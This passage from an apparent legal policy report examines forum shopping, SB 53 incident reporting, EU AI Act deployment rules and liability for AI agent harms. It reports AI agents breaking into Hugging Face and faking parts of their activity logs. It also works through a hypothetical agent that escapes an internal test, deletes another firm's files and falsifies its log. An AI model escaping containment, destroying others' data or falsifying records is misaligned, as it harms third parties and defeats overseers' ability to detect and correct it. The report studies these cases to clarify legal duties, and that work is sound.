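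One expert on the panel supported guidance but doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the engineers' case. If the expert is right, the Justice Department could approve joint testing or incident reports on ordinary competition grounds, but a letter approving a simple halt would rest on a justification that the Supreme Court has already rejected.

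## Forum shopping and its effects

The subscribers in Buist v. Anthropic had to sue in federal court, because state courts cannot hear claims under the Sherman Act. Most people who want a ruling on AI have more choice, often between state and federal court or between federal districts, and occasionally between individual judges. Companies can also choose between regulators and between countries.

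### How people choose a forum

Lawyers call the choice between state and federal court "vertical" forum shopping. Borchers, in *The Real Risk of Forum Shopping*, describes it as the evil that the Supreme Court meant to stop in Erie Railroad v. Tompkins (1938). A passing train injured Harry Tompkins as he walked beside the track in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania courts treated people walking there as trespassers, so he sued in federal court in New York, where judges applied their own, more generous common law. Since Erie, federal courts have had to apply state law to state claims, but they still have their own judges, procedures and rules on standing. A plaintiff who prefers state court may not get to stay there, because the defendant can "remove" the case if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court.

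Federal law also often lets a plaintiff sue in any of several districts. Around 1952 Helene Curtis asked a federal court in New York to declare a Procter & Gamble patent invalid, and Procter & Gamble sued for infringement in Texas. Judge Irving Kaufman called Procter & Gamble's tactics "forum shopping with a vengeance". *Forum Crowding* identifies his decision as the first by a district court to use the phrase. A defendant who objects to the plaintiff's choice can ask the judge to transfer the case to another district.

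The Federal Lawyer's *Forum Shoppers Beware* (2024) defines judge shopping as a plaintiff seeking one particular judge. Some federal courthouses have only one judge, who hears nearly every case filed there. According to Patently-O's *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment "Policy"* (2024), Republican state attorneys general have filed numerous challenges to federal policy in such courthouses in Texas. The doctors who challenged the FDA over mifepristone sued in Amarillo, where their umbrella group had incorporated three months earlier. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, who heard almost every civil case there, suspended the drug's approval in April 2023. The Supreme Court put his order on hold two weeks later and ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs had no standing.

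Companies can sometimes choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed the legal form of its bank, which moved it from one federal supervisor to another, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The new supervisor had a reputation for being gentler. Both agencies got their funding from the banks they supervised, which gave them a reason to keep those banks happy. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the financial crisis. Applicants can also choose between countries, as Stephen Thaler did with his DABUS patent applications. He can still cite the patent that South Africa granted without examination.

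### What a change of court does to a case

Plaintiffs' win rates in federal civil cases suggest that the choice of court affects outcomes. In a 1995 study of three million cases, Clermont and Eisenberg found that plaintiffs won 58 percent of the judgments in cases that stayed where they were filed, but only 29 percent in cases that a judge had transferred. They defend these results in *Simplifying the Choice of Forum* (1997).

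The rival explanation is that transferred cases are weaker to begin with. Many plaintiffs win by default because the defendant never responds, and a defendant who never responds doesn't ask for a transfer. Defaults made up about 32 percent of judgments in the cases that stayed and about 4 percent in the transferred ones. Steinberg's *Simplifying the Choice of Forum* (1997), which disagrees with "almost all of their conclusions," points out that this 28-point gap nearly matches the 29-point gap in win rates.

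Of every 100 judgments in cases that stayed, plaintiffs won 58, including 32 by default. Of every 100 in transferred cases, they won 29, including 4 by default. Without the defaults, they won 26 of 68 contested cases that stayed (38 percent) and 25 of 96 that were transferred (26 percent). The similar win counts, 26 and 25, are misleading because removing defaults also reduces the number of cases. Clermont and Eisenberg's own figures without defaults are 41 and 27 percent.

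They then used regression to control for other recorded differences between the cases, and estimated that a transfer by itself cuts a plaintiff's chance of winning from 50 percent to 40 percent. In a later study of lawsuits between citizens of different states, they estimated that removal from state to federal court cuts it from 50 percent to 39 percent. A change in state law does not explain these drops, since a transferred or removed case between citizens of different states normally stays under the same state's law. Plaintiffs also give up more often after a transfer, and the win rates do not count those cases.

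Regression can control only for what is in court records, which do not show how strong the evidence was. A plaintiff with a weak case may have more reason to file somewhere inconvenient, hoping the defendant will pay to avoid the trouble, so some of the remaining drop could come from weaker cases. Clermont and Eisenberg also accept that transferred cases are unusual, because judges transfer a case only when the choice of court seems to matter a lot. Defendants asked for a transfer in fewer than 5 percent of cases. The study is good evidence that the choice of court can affect who wins, but not that it usually does. It also does not measure how much judges differ in reading an unclear statute, which matters most in a test case.

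### Courts that compete for cases

Some judges want more cases, for prestige, to benefit local businesses or to help their re-election. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) argues that these judges have a reason to favour plaintiffs, because plaintiffs choose the court. Even a few such judges can matter, because their courts will attract a disproportionate share of the cases.

A well-known example of a court attracting forum shoppers is the Eastern District of Texas, which has about 1 percent of the US population. Until 2017 a patent owner could sue a company almost anywhere it sold its products. Judges in East Texas changed how they assigned cases, managed the exchange of evidence and granted transfers to attract patent owners. The district received almost a quarter of the country's patent suits in 2012 and 2013, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.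 At its peak the district received more than 40 percent, and one judge, Rodney Gilstrap, handled a quarter of all US patent cases, according to Patent Progress' *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020).

In TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods (2017), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner can sue an American company only in the state where it is incorporated, or in a district where it has allegedly infringed the patent and has a regular place of business. The Eastern District of Texas's share of patent suits fell to about 10 percent. In 2019 Apple closed both of its stores in the district and opened one just outside it, though it did not say patent suits were the reason.

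Many technology companies have offices in Austin, which is in the Western District of Texas, so patent owners could still sue them there. In 2018 Alan Albright, a former patent lawyer, became the only federal judge in Waco, in the same district, and invited patent owners to file in his court. He was soon handling 20 percent of the country's patent litigation, according to Reilly's guest post on a patent appeals blog. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be split at random among 12 judges. Filings in Waco fell, and East Texas became the busiest patent court again. TC Heartland and the Waco order each stopped one form of forum shopping, but both times patent owners moved to another Texas court.

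This competition also harms people who have no part in it. *Forum Crowding* found that other cases may get "short shrift" in some courts crowded with patent suits. The competition also occurs outside the United States. *Forum Selling Abroad*, which draws on interviews with German lawyers, judges and court officials, found evidence of it in German patent, press and antitrust law. It also describes how judges who attract cases can gain promotion and resources.

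No court appears to be competing for AI cases in this way. To do so, a judge would need plaintiffs who could choose among many courts and an assignment system that reliably sent their cases to that judge.

### Random assignment and narrower injunctions

On 12 March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, announced a policy against judge shopping. Under the policy, when a plaintiff asks a court to block or compel a state or federal government action, the court should assign the case to a judge chosen at random from the whole district. According to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's website, a nearby courthouse matters less when a ruling may affect a whole state or the country.

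The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) followed three days later. It suggests, for example, that the only judge in a courthouse share cases with judges elsewhere in the district. But the covering memo, reprinted in *Federal Courts Now Require That Judicial Assignments Be Randomly Assigned District-Wide* (2024), says the policies should not be viewed as "impairing a court's authority or discretion". By statute, each district court divides up its own work. The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, decided within weeks not to change how it assigns cases.

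The policy does not cover most disputes between private parties. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024) reported criticism that it appeared to leave out patent and bankruptcy cases. That is odd, because patent cases had led Chief Justice John Roberts to call for a study of case assignment in 2021, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Judicial conference issues policy regarding random assignment of judges* (2024). Random assignment also does not stop a plaintiff from choosing the district. In August 2025 Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI under antitrust law in Fort Worth, Texas, although both defendants are based in California. Judge Mark Pittman drily encouraged the parties to consider moving their headquarters to Fort Worth.

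*Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025) made winning before a sympathetic judge less valuable. Before the June 2025 decision, one federal judge could stop the government from enforcing a policy against anyone in the country, so challengers had to persuade only one judge, while the government had to win every case. Six justices held that these universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may still order whatever is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if that also benefits other people.

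Plaintiffs can still get broad protection through class actions, orders under the Administrative Procedure Act (which governs federal agencies), and suits by associations and states (Sohoni 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026), courts had issued nationwide injunctions against the second Trump administration in 34 cases before the decision, and 14 of those injunctions were still in effect a year later. By then, courts had issued them in another 16 cases, a slower pace but still high by historical standards.

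A developer challenging a state AI law has fewer options. The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to state officials. A class action requires a group too large for everyone to join the suit individually, and there are only a few frontier developers. The most promising route is a suit by a trade association, which can sue on behalf of its members and win an injunction that protects all of them. NetChoice already does this for internet companies.

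### Three suits in San Francisco

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. Four other nonprofits sued OpenAI and its competitors there on 12 November, and California sued OpenAI there on 16 November. The plaintiffs most likely chose the court for its location rather than because they expected it to be friendly. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California lets plaintiffs sue a company in the county of its principal place of business. The Raine family had sued there in August 2025, probably for the same reason.

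The three choices were not fully independent either. Tyler Whitmer of LASST and the law firm Gerstein Harrow are counsel in both nonprofit suits. The state's lawyers work in San Francisco, a few streets from the court.

Choosing state court over federal court probably mattered more. All three suits rely on California's unfair competition law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) report this for the two November cases. If the Aetna precedent applies, a nonprofit can sue under that law because its staff spent time on the problem. The mifepristone ruling would probably prevent a nonprofit from suing on that basis in federal court.

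The defendants would find it hard to remove these cases to federal court. A defendant can remove a case that turns on federal law, but these claims arise under state law, and a federal defence such as preemption is not normally enough. A defendant can also remove a case between citizens of different states, unless a properly served defendant is a citizen of the state where the suit began. OpenAI is a citizen of California for this purpose. Some federal courts have let defendants avoid this rule by removing a case before the plaintiff serves the complaint. That would not work if the Attorney General sued, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

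If OpenAI moved LASST's case to federal court and LASST lacked standing there, the case would return to state court rather than end, because a federal judge who lacks jurisdiction over a removed case has to send it back. OpenAI would have spent months on the move and would still face the case in state court.

If the federal court kept the case, LASST might win a much narrower order than it could in state court. CASA concerned injunctions against the government, but it relied on general limits on federal courts' powers, so a judge might confine the order to what LASST itself needs. California courts can issue "public injunctions" under the unfair competition law, which protect people outside the case. A federal ruling on section 1714.46 would also be only a prediction of how California's Supreme Court would read it.

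Other plaintiffs have chosen federal court. British Columbia sued OpenAI there, in San Francisco, over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, as Bot Mutiny noted in its report on LASST. Two courts in the same city could therefore reach different conclusions about what OpenAI owes people who never used its products, and only a California appeal court could settle the state-law part of that question.

Plaintiffs in California cannot choose their judge, but each side in a civil case can reject one judge without proving bias. Because both sides have this right, it is a much fairer form of judge shopping than filing in Amarillo.

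### Where developers sue

A developer that challenges a state law usually has to sue in that state, but it can choose the district. In California, X Corp. challenged the social media law in the Eastern District, NetChoice challenged the children's code in the Northern District, and xAI challenged AB 2013 in the Central District. The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from all three districts, which reduces the effect of this choice.

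The choice of which state's law to challenge matters more, because it determines which federal appeals court would hear the case. xAI's suit in Minnesota went to the Eighth Circuit, which put the law on hold, and its suit in Colorado would have gone to the Tenth. California, New York and Illinois now define a reportable AI incident in the same way, so a developer that objects to the definition could seek a ruling from the Ninth, Second or Seventh Circuit. For a compelled-speech claim, a developer would probably prefer the Ninth, which ruled for X in 2024. In 2001, the Second Circuit upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury under the lenient test that xAI wants courts to narrow. A win against one state would not bind the other two, but it would give their legislators and attorneys general a reason to hesitate.

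Developers can also influence where other people sue them. X's terms of service, for example, require users to bring their claims in northern Texas. That clause cannot bind people who never agreed to it, such as someone whose server an AI agent has attacked, but moving headquarters also affects those people. If a developer left California for Texas, people harmed elsewhere could generally sue it in California only over conduct connected with California.

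### Choosing a state or country by its sandbox

Utah's and Texas's sandboxes offer different terms, and EU member states will have some freedom in how they run theirs. Firms seem to have good reason to compare these terms, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do. Doctronic, a New York company, went to Utah to test its AI for renewing prescriptions, and Utah's promise not to enforce its licensing law was presumably part of the attraction. But relaxed rules did not draw many firms to Arizona's financial sandbox, where only 14 had taken part after at least five years. Relief from a state's rules applies only within that state, so a firm also has to want customers there.

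The EU's rules create a stronger incentive to forum shop, because Article 58 of the AI Act directs the Commission to ensure that taking part in one member state's sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU. A firm could choose the least demanding authority and use that authority's exit report in all 27 countries. It is still hard to test Ahern's worry that firms will do this, because member states have until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes.

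Frontier developers have less room for forum shopping within the EU, because the Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models in every member state. Under EU privacy law, by contrast, the country where a company has its main European establishment generally determines which national regulator takes the lead, so Ireland supervises many of the largest American technology companies. A frontier developer can still choose where it runs an unreleased model. If the AI Act turns out to cover some internal use, a developer could keep that use outside the EU until the model was ready for sale, though the Commission might argue that the Act still applied.

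### Whether several courts give better law

The main defence of a wide choice of courts is that the law improves when several judges consider a question before a higher court settles it. Each judge sees different facts and can test the others' reasoning. In the DABUS litigation, Justice Beach's ruling that an AI could be an inventor gave the Australian appeal court and courts abroad a reasoned argument to answer. Klerman and Reilly object to judges who change their practices to attract plaintiffs, but Jotwell's review notes that they do not appear to object to variation between courts in itself.

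This defence relies on a question being heard by a representative sample of courts, and forum shopping biases that sample. Suppose 5 of a state's 20 judges think a developer can be liable for whatever its agents do, and the other 15 disagree. If plaintiffs can find those five and file only with them, every published ruling will favour liability. An appeal court reading the rulings would see only agreement, even though three quarters of the state's judges reject that view.

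Filing in many courts at once has a similar effect. Eight states sued OpenAI over its safety claims on the same day. If each court independently had a 20 percent chance of accepting a legal theory, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent. Courts read each other's decisions, so the actual chance is probably lower. A win also achieves less for a plaintiff than a nationwide injunction would, because a ruling in Iowa does not bind Kansas. But OpenAI would still have to defend eight cases, and one loss could make it change its advertising nationally.

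Conflicting duties have so far been a less serious problem than companies suggest. A developer that must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours. Duties truly conflict only when one authority forbids what another demands, which is roughly what the Justice Department alleged about Colorado's original AI Act. More often, the strictest forum sets a company's practice everywhere. If a San Francisco judge orders OpenAI to monitor its tests more closely, the company is unlikely to keep a laxer system for tests in other states.

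One court can have a great deal of influence over people who had no say in choosing its judges, so it matters how a case got there. The Judicial Conference's committee was worried about the appearance of judge shopping as well as its effects on outcomes. A ruling against OpenAI in its home city is hard to dismiss as the result of forum shopping, but a ruling against a state would be easy to dismiss, even if its reasoning were sound, if the court had been chosen for its one sympathetic judge.

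The defence is also weak for AI at present because the two sides mostly take different questions to different courts. Groups that want stricter duties prefer to ask California's courts what developers owe, while developers prefer to ask federal courts whether states may impose such duties at all. Few questions have yet come before several courts, so there are few answers to compare.

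## Which route fits liability, disclosure and deployment duties

Only the liability question needs a trial, because it depends so much on the facts. The disclosure question is mainly about a few phrases in SB 53, which an agency could explain in writing. The deployment question depends on what the EU means by placing a model on the market. The European Commission has already published its reading of that phrase, so the next step is for a provider to contest it.

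The table gives the best first step for each question among the routes that force or request an answer. The times are rough estimates.

| Question | Best first route | Whom the answer binds | Likely time | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A damages suit in a California court by someone whose property an agent damaged | The parties, then all California trial courts after a published appeal | Three to six years | The developer settles |
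| Disclosure | An application to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) for a declaratory decision | Cal OES and the applicant, but probably not the Attorney General | Two to six months | Cal OES declines to answer |
| Deployment | A challenge in the EU's General Court to a Commission fine | The Commission and, in practice, every provider in the EU | Two to four years after the fine | The Commission never issues a fine |

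### Finding the right victim

Letters, opinions and sandbox agreements do not stop third parties from suing, so only a court or a legislature can decide what a developer owes them. The choice of plaintiff matters in a test case because negligence law does not protect against every kind of loss. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income when the leak had not damaged their property. If an agent's break-in caused only lost staff time and sales, the victim's claim might fail for the same reason, however careless the developer was. A victim whose data the agent destroyed would have a better claim, although the developer could still dispute whether data counts as property.

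The victim also has to want a ruling more than a payment, as an insurer might. An insurer that pays for a customer's loss can generally take over the customer's right to sue whoever caused it. Insurers expect to pay for more break-ins by AI agents, so a rule that developers must bear the cost would be worth far more to them than any single claim. Some may also insure developers, which would make them less keen on such a rule.

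OpenAI has hinted at one defence, arguing that the state's suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Even if this is true, it may not help much. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two barges sank in a storm that their tugs could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible, because a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. California courts also treat industry custom as evidence of care, but not as conclusive.

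The quickest binding answer would probably come from an appeal after the victim lost early. In California the judge, not the jury, decides whether a defendant owed a duty of care. If the judge dismissed the case because developers owe strangers no duty for what their AI agents do without instructions, the victim could appeal immediately. If the judge let the case continue, the developer normally could not appeal immediately, and could offer to settle while the case went on. An early dismissal also costs both sides little, but the public would learn the rule without finding out what had happened inside the company.

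### A worked example under SB 53

Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's internal test and deletes files on another company's servers. The damage comes to $2 million, and nobody is hurt. The developer wants to know whether it has to report the escape to Cal OES.

Whether loss of control that damages only property is a "critical safety incident" under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not need a test case. The Act defines the term twice, once for developers' reports and once for whistleblower protection, and both definitions limit loss of control to death or injury. Theft of model weights that damages property counts under the whistleblower definition but not the reporting one, which suggests that legislators knew how to include property damage. The Act calls for a liberal reading, but a court is unlikely to use that to add words that the legislature used in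 one definition and left out of the other.

The main doubt is about the deception clause, so suppose that the agent also falsified its activity log. This is realistic. Shortly after the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but a later report by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their logs, according to Mission Local. The state official who said that the breach fell below the reporting threshold spoke on 10 August, before that report came out.

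The safest first step is to report the incident under protest within the 15-day limit. When giving the reasons the incident qualifies, as the form requires, the developer could write that it may fall under the deception clause, while reserving the right to argue otherwise. Cal OES has to review the report but need not say whether it was required. The office can pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Reports are exempt from public records requests, but that exemption does not clearly stop a plaintiff from demanding the report in a lawsuit.

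The developer could then ask for a ruling under California's Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a person apply to a state agency for a "declaratory decision" on how a statute within the agency's primary jurisdiction applies to specified circumstances. The agency has 60 days to decide, set a timetable or decline. Cal OES could decline because the Attorney General enforces SB 53, or because it prefers not to commit itself. If it issued a decision, it would have to give reasons, and the developer could ask a court to review it.

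A legislator could ask the Attorney General the same question, and the Attorney General's published opinion would carry more weight. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, would be an obvious choice to make the request, since she said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. The Attorney General might refuse, because the office may soon have to enforce the law against the companies concerned.

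If both offices refused, the developer could sue the Attorney General in state court for a declaration of its duties. The judge could also refuse, on the ground that a declaration was not "necessary or proper at the time". The Attorney General would probably argue that the dispute is moot once the developer has reported. California courts may still decide a moot question if it is of broad public interest and likely to recur, as this one seems to be.

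A judge who took the case could settle two useful points of law without a trial. One is whether the exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" covers a test of hacking skill in which the agent unexpectedly deceives its developer. The other is what "materially increased" catastrophic risk means, which depends on the baseline. A surprising escape would often qualify if the baseline is what the developer believed before the incident, but few escapes would if it is the danger that similar models already pose. Deciding whether this particular agent met that standard would take expert evidence.

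Few developers would go this far for their own benefit. Suppose a developer sees a 20 percent chance that the Attorney General will discover an unreported escape, and a 30 percent chance that a court would then rule that the developer should have reported it. Even at the maximum penalty, staying silent would cost an average of $60,000 (0.2 × 0.3 × $1 million), probably less than the legal fees for a test case. The chance of discovery may be low. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

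Somebody else may therefore have to raise the question. The company that lost its files could report the incident through the same channel, but Cal OES does not have to review reports from the public. An employee has more leverage. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. If the employer retaliated, the employee could sue and recover legal fees. The court would have to consider what a reasonable person could think the reporting duty covers, but it might not decide what the duty actually covers.

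### Contesting the Commission's reading

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of what the Commission counts as placing a model on the market. Most are ordinary releases, such as offering a model for download, but one is internal use that is essential to a product or service, or that affects people's rights. Recital 97 only leaves such use outside an exclusion, whereas the guidelines state that it counts as placing a model on the market.

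On this reading, a developer that depends on an unreleased model to maintain its commercial product probably has to follow Article 55. A test of a model's hacking ability is much harder to fit into the example, because no product depends on the test and the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore fall outside it.

Another part of the guidelines could cover such a test. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the first stage of training, and treats anything the developer later builds from that run as the same model. It could therefore argue that the duties already apply to an internal version that shares its pre-training with a product on sale in Europe. Signatories to the code of practice similarly recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before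 release. The clearest remaining gap is a model that a company trains separately and never sells.

A provider would have good arguments against the Commission. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and a company does not obviously supply a model to itself. Pistillo noted that the Act's wording on a company's own use concerns only AI systems. The Court of Justice has also held that a recital cannot override the operative text. The Commission's best reply is that Recital 97 would have no reason to exclude some internal uses if internal use never counted.

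The provider could not sue over the guidelines, just as Meta could not sue over the data protection opinion. It would need a formal decision to challenge. A fine is the surest kind to challenge, and the Act lets EU judges cancel, reduce or increase it. The provider could tell the AI Office that it uses a model internally, explain why it thinks Article 55 does not apply, and wait for the Office to act. It would risk a very large fine over a definition, and the most likely result is a private compromise.

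Meta would be a better challenger than OpenAI because it refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, as PPC Land reported. OpenAI signed it and would have to explain why it had accepted that it should manage risks before release. Asking the Commission to add an example about internal testing to its guidelines would cost less than a challenge. When the Commission publishes how it will use its powers, EU courts expect it to follow that policy or justify departing from it, so the example would give providers some protection from fines but none from claims for damages.

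California's SB 53 does not define "extensively internally" but holds each large developer to its own published framework, which leaves part of the deployment question to developers. A company could, for example, define the phrase in its framework as use by more than 100 employees, and the Attorney General could hold it to that number until it published a revised framework. A developer could clarify its disclosure duties the same way, by promising to report every escape that damages someone else's property.

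### Writing the answer instead

A rule can cover every developer at once, without waiting for harm or a lawsuit. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to decide how to treat harmless escapes. State agencies there normally publish a proposed rule and take comments for 60 days, so the office could decide within a year, sooner than a contested court case could. Large developers would probably follow the New York rule everywhere, though one of them could challenge it in court. The rule would not answer the liability question.

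California's process for updating definitions is weaker. The Department of Technology has to make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether people can tell in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both tests would also suit the definition of a critical safety incident, and its deception clause would do badly on both. Even if the legislature added that definition to the list, the department could only recommend a change.

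Legislators could make the change themselves. At an October hearing, California lawmakers questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring brief reports on a wide range of surprising or dangerous events, keeping the narrow definitions for more onerous disclosures, and letting an agency adjust the details by rule. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, goes some way towards this, since three of its four triggers for a report require no harm.

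For liability, the main alternative to a test case is a safe harbour, which protects developers that meet a set standard. California considered one in SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version and describes it as giving civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. The Attorney General would have chosen the certifying bodies. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an early version of the bill, which would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person rebutted this with evidence.

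Legislators removed that protection before the bill became law on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations". Those bodies will assess AI risks, but the summary of the final bill mentions no legal benefit for a developer that passes an assessment. A developer could still use a good assessment to help persuade a jury that it was careful.

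A safe harbour would have let developers know their duties before an accident, which a lawsuit cannot do. But it would also have discouraged the lawsuits in which courts explain what reasonable care means, and left much of that work to private certifiers, who have a reason to be lenient if they need developers' business. The presumption would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it applied only to models certified at the time of the injury, and OpenAI was still testing the model mainly responsible.

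### Who chooses the facts

Getting an unclear rule settled takes money and information, and frontier developers have more of both than most of the people their agents might harm. A developer could wait for a mild incident, report it promptly and seek a ruling on those facts. The resulting rule could then apply to much worse incidents.

Control over the evidence may matter more than the choice of incident. Mission Local reported that the METR and Redwood researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. If a developer and a regulator based their agreed facts on that investigation, those facts would cover the agents' behaviour well but include very little about the managers' decisions, which are central to negligence.

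Regulators and companies also often draw on the same few experts. In November, Ziosi and colleagues published a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves do not show that the report is biased.

These problems are worst when nobody argues the other side, as with a no-action letter or a private talk with the AI Office. In a contested lawsuit, the opponent can demand documents and question witnesses. Plaintiffs also select facts. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November chose the most alarming incidents they could find.

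Public money could help people with small claims take their cases to judgment. A fund modelled on the Australian Taxation Office's programme could require repayment out of any settlement, which would make settling quietly less attractive but leave the decision to the claimant.

Third parties can also take part in someone else's case. California courts can let people with an interest in a dispute join it, and appeal courts often accept written arguments from outsiders. The EU's General Court is stricter with advocacy groups, which have to show an interest in the result, while member states can join any case. Outsiders who only submit arguments can improve the legal reasoning but cannot demand a company's documents.

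Publishing anonymised answers would help companies and campaigners that never go to court. Cal OES's annual summary must cover the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Read literally, that requirement leaves out reports of incidents that turned out not to qualify, which would show most clearly where the threshold lies. The office could add a short account of each, with its reasons. There are so few frontier developers that readers would easily recognise some incidents, so the office might have to delay publication or combine similar cases. Companies that report would still face more scrutiny than competitors that don't, a problem Arnold and Llerena also see in voluntary disclosure. A broader duty to report would reduce this difference in scrutiny.
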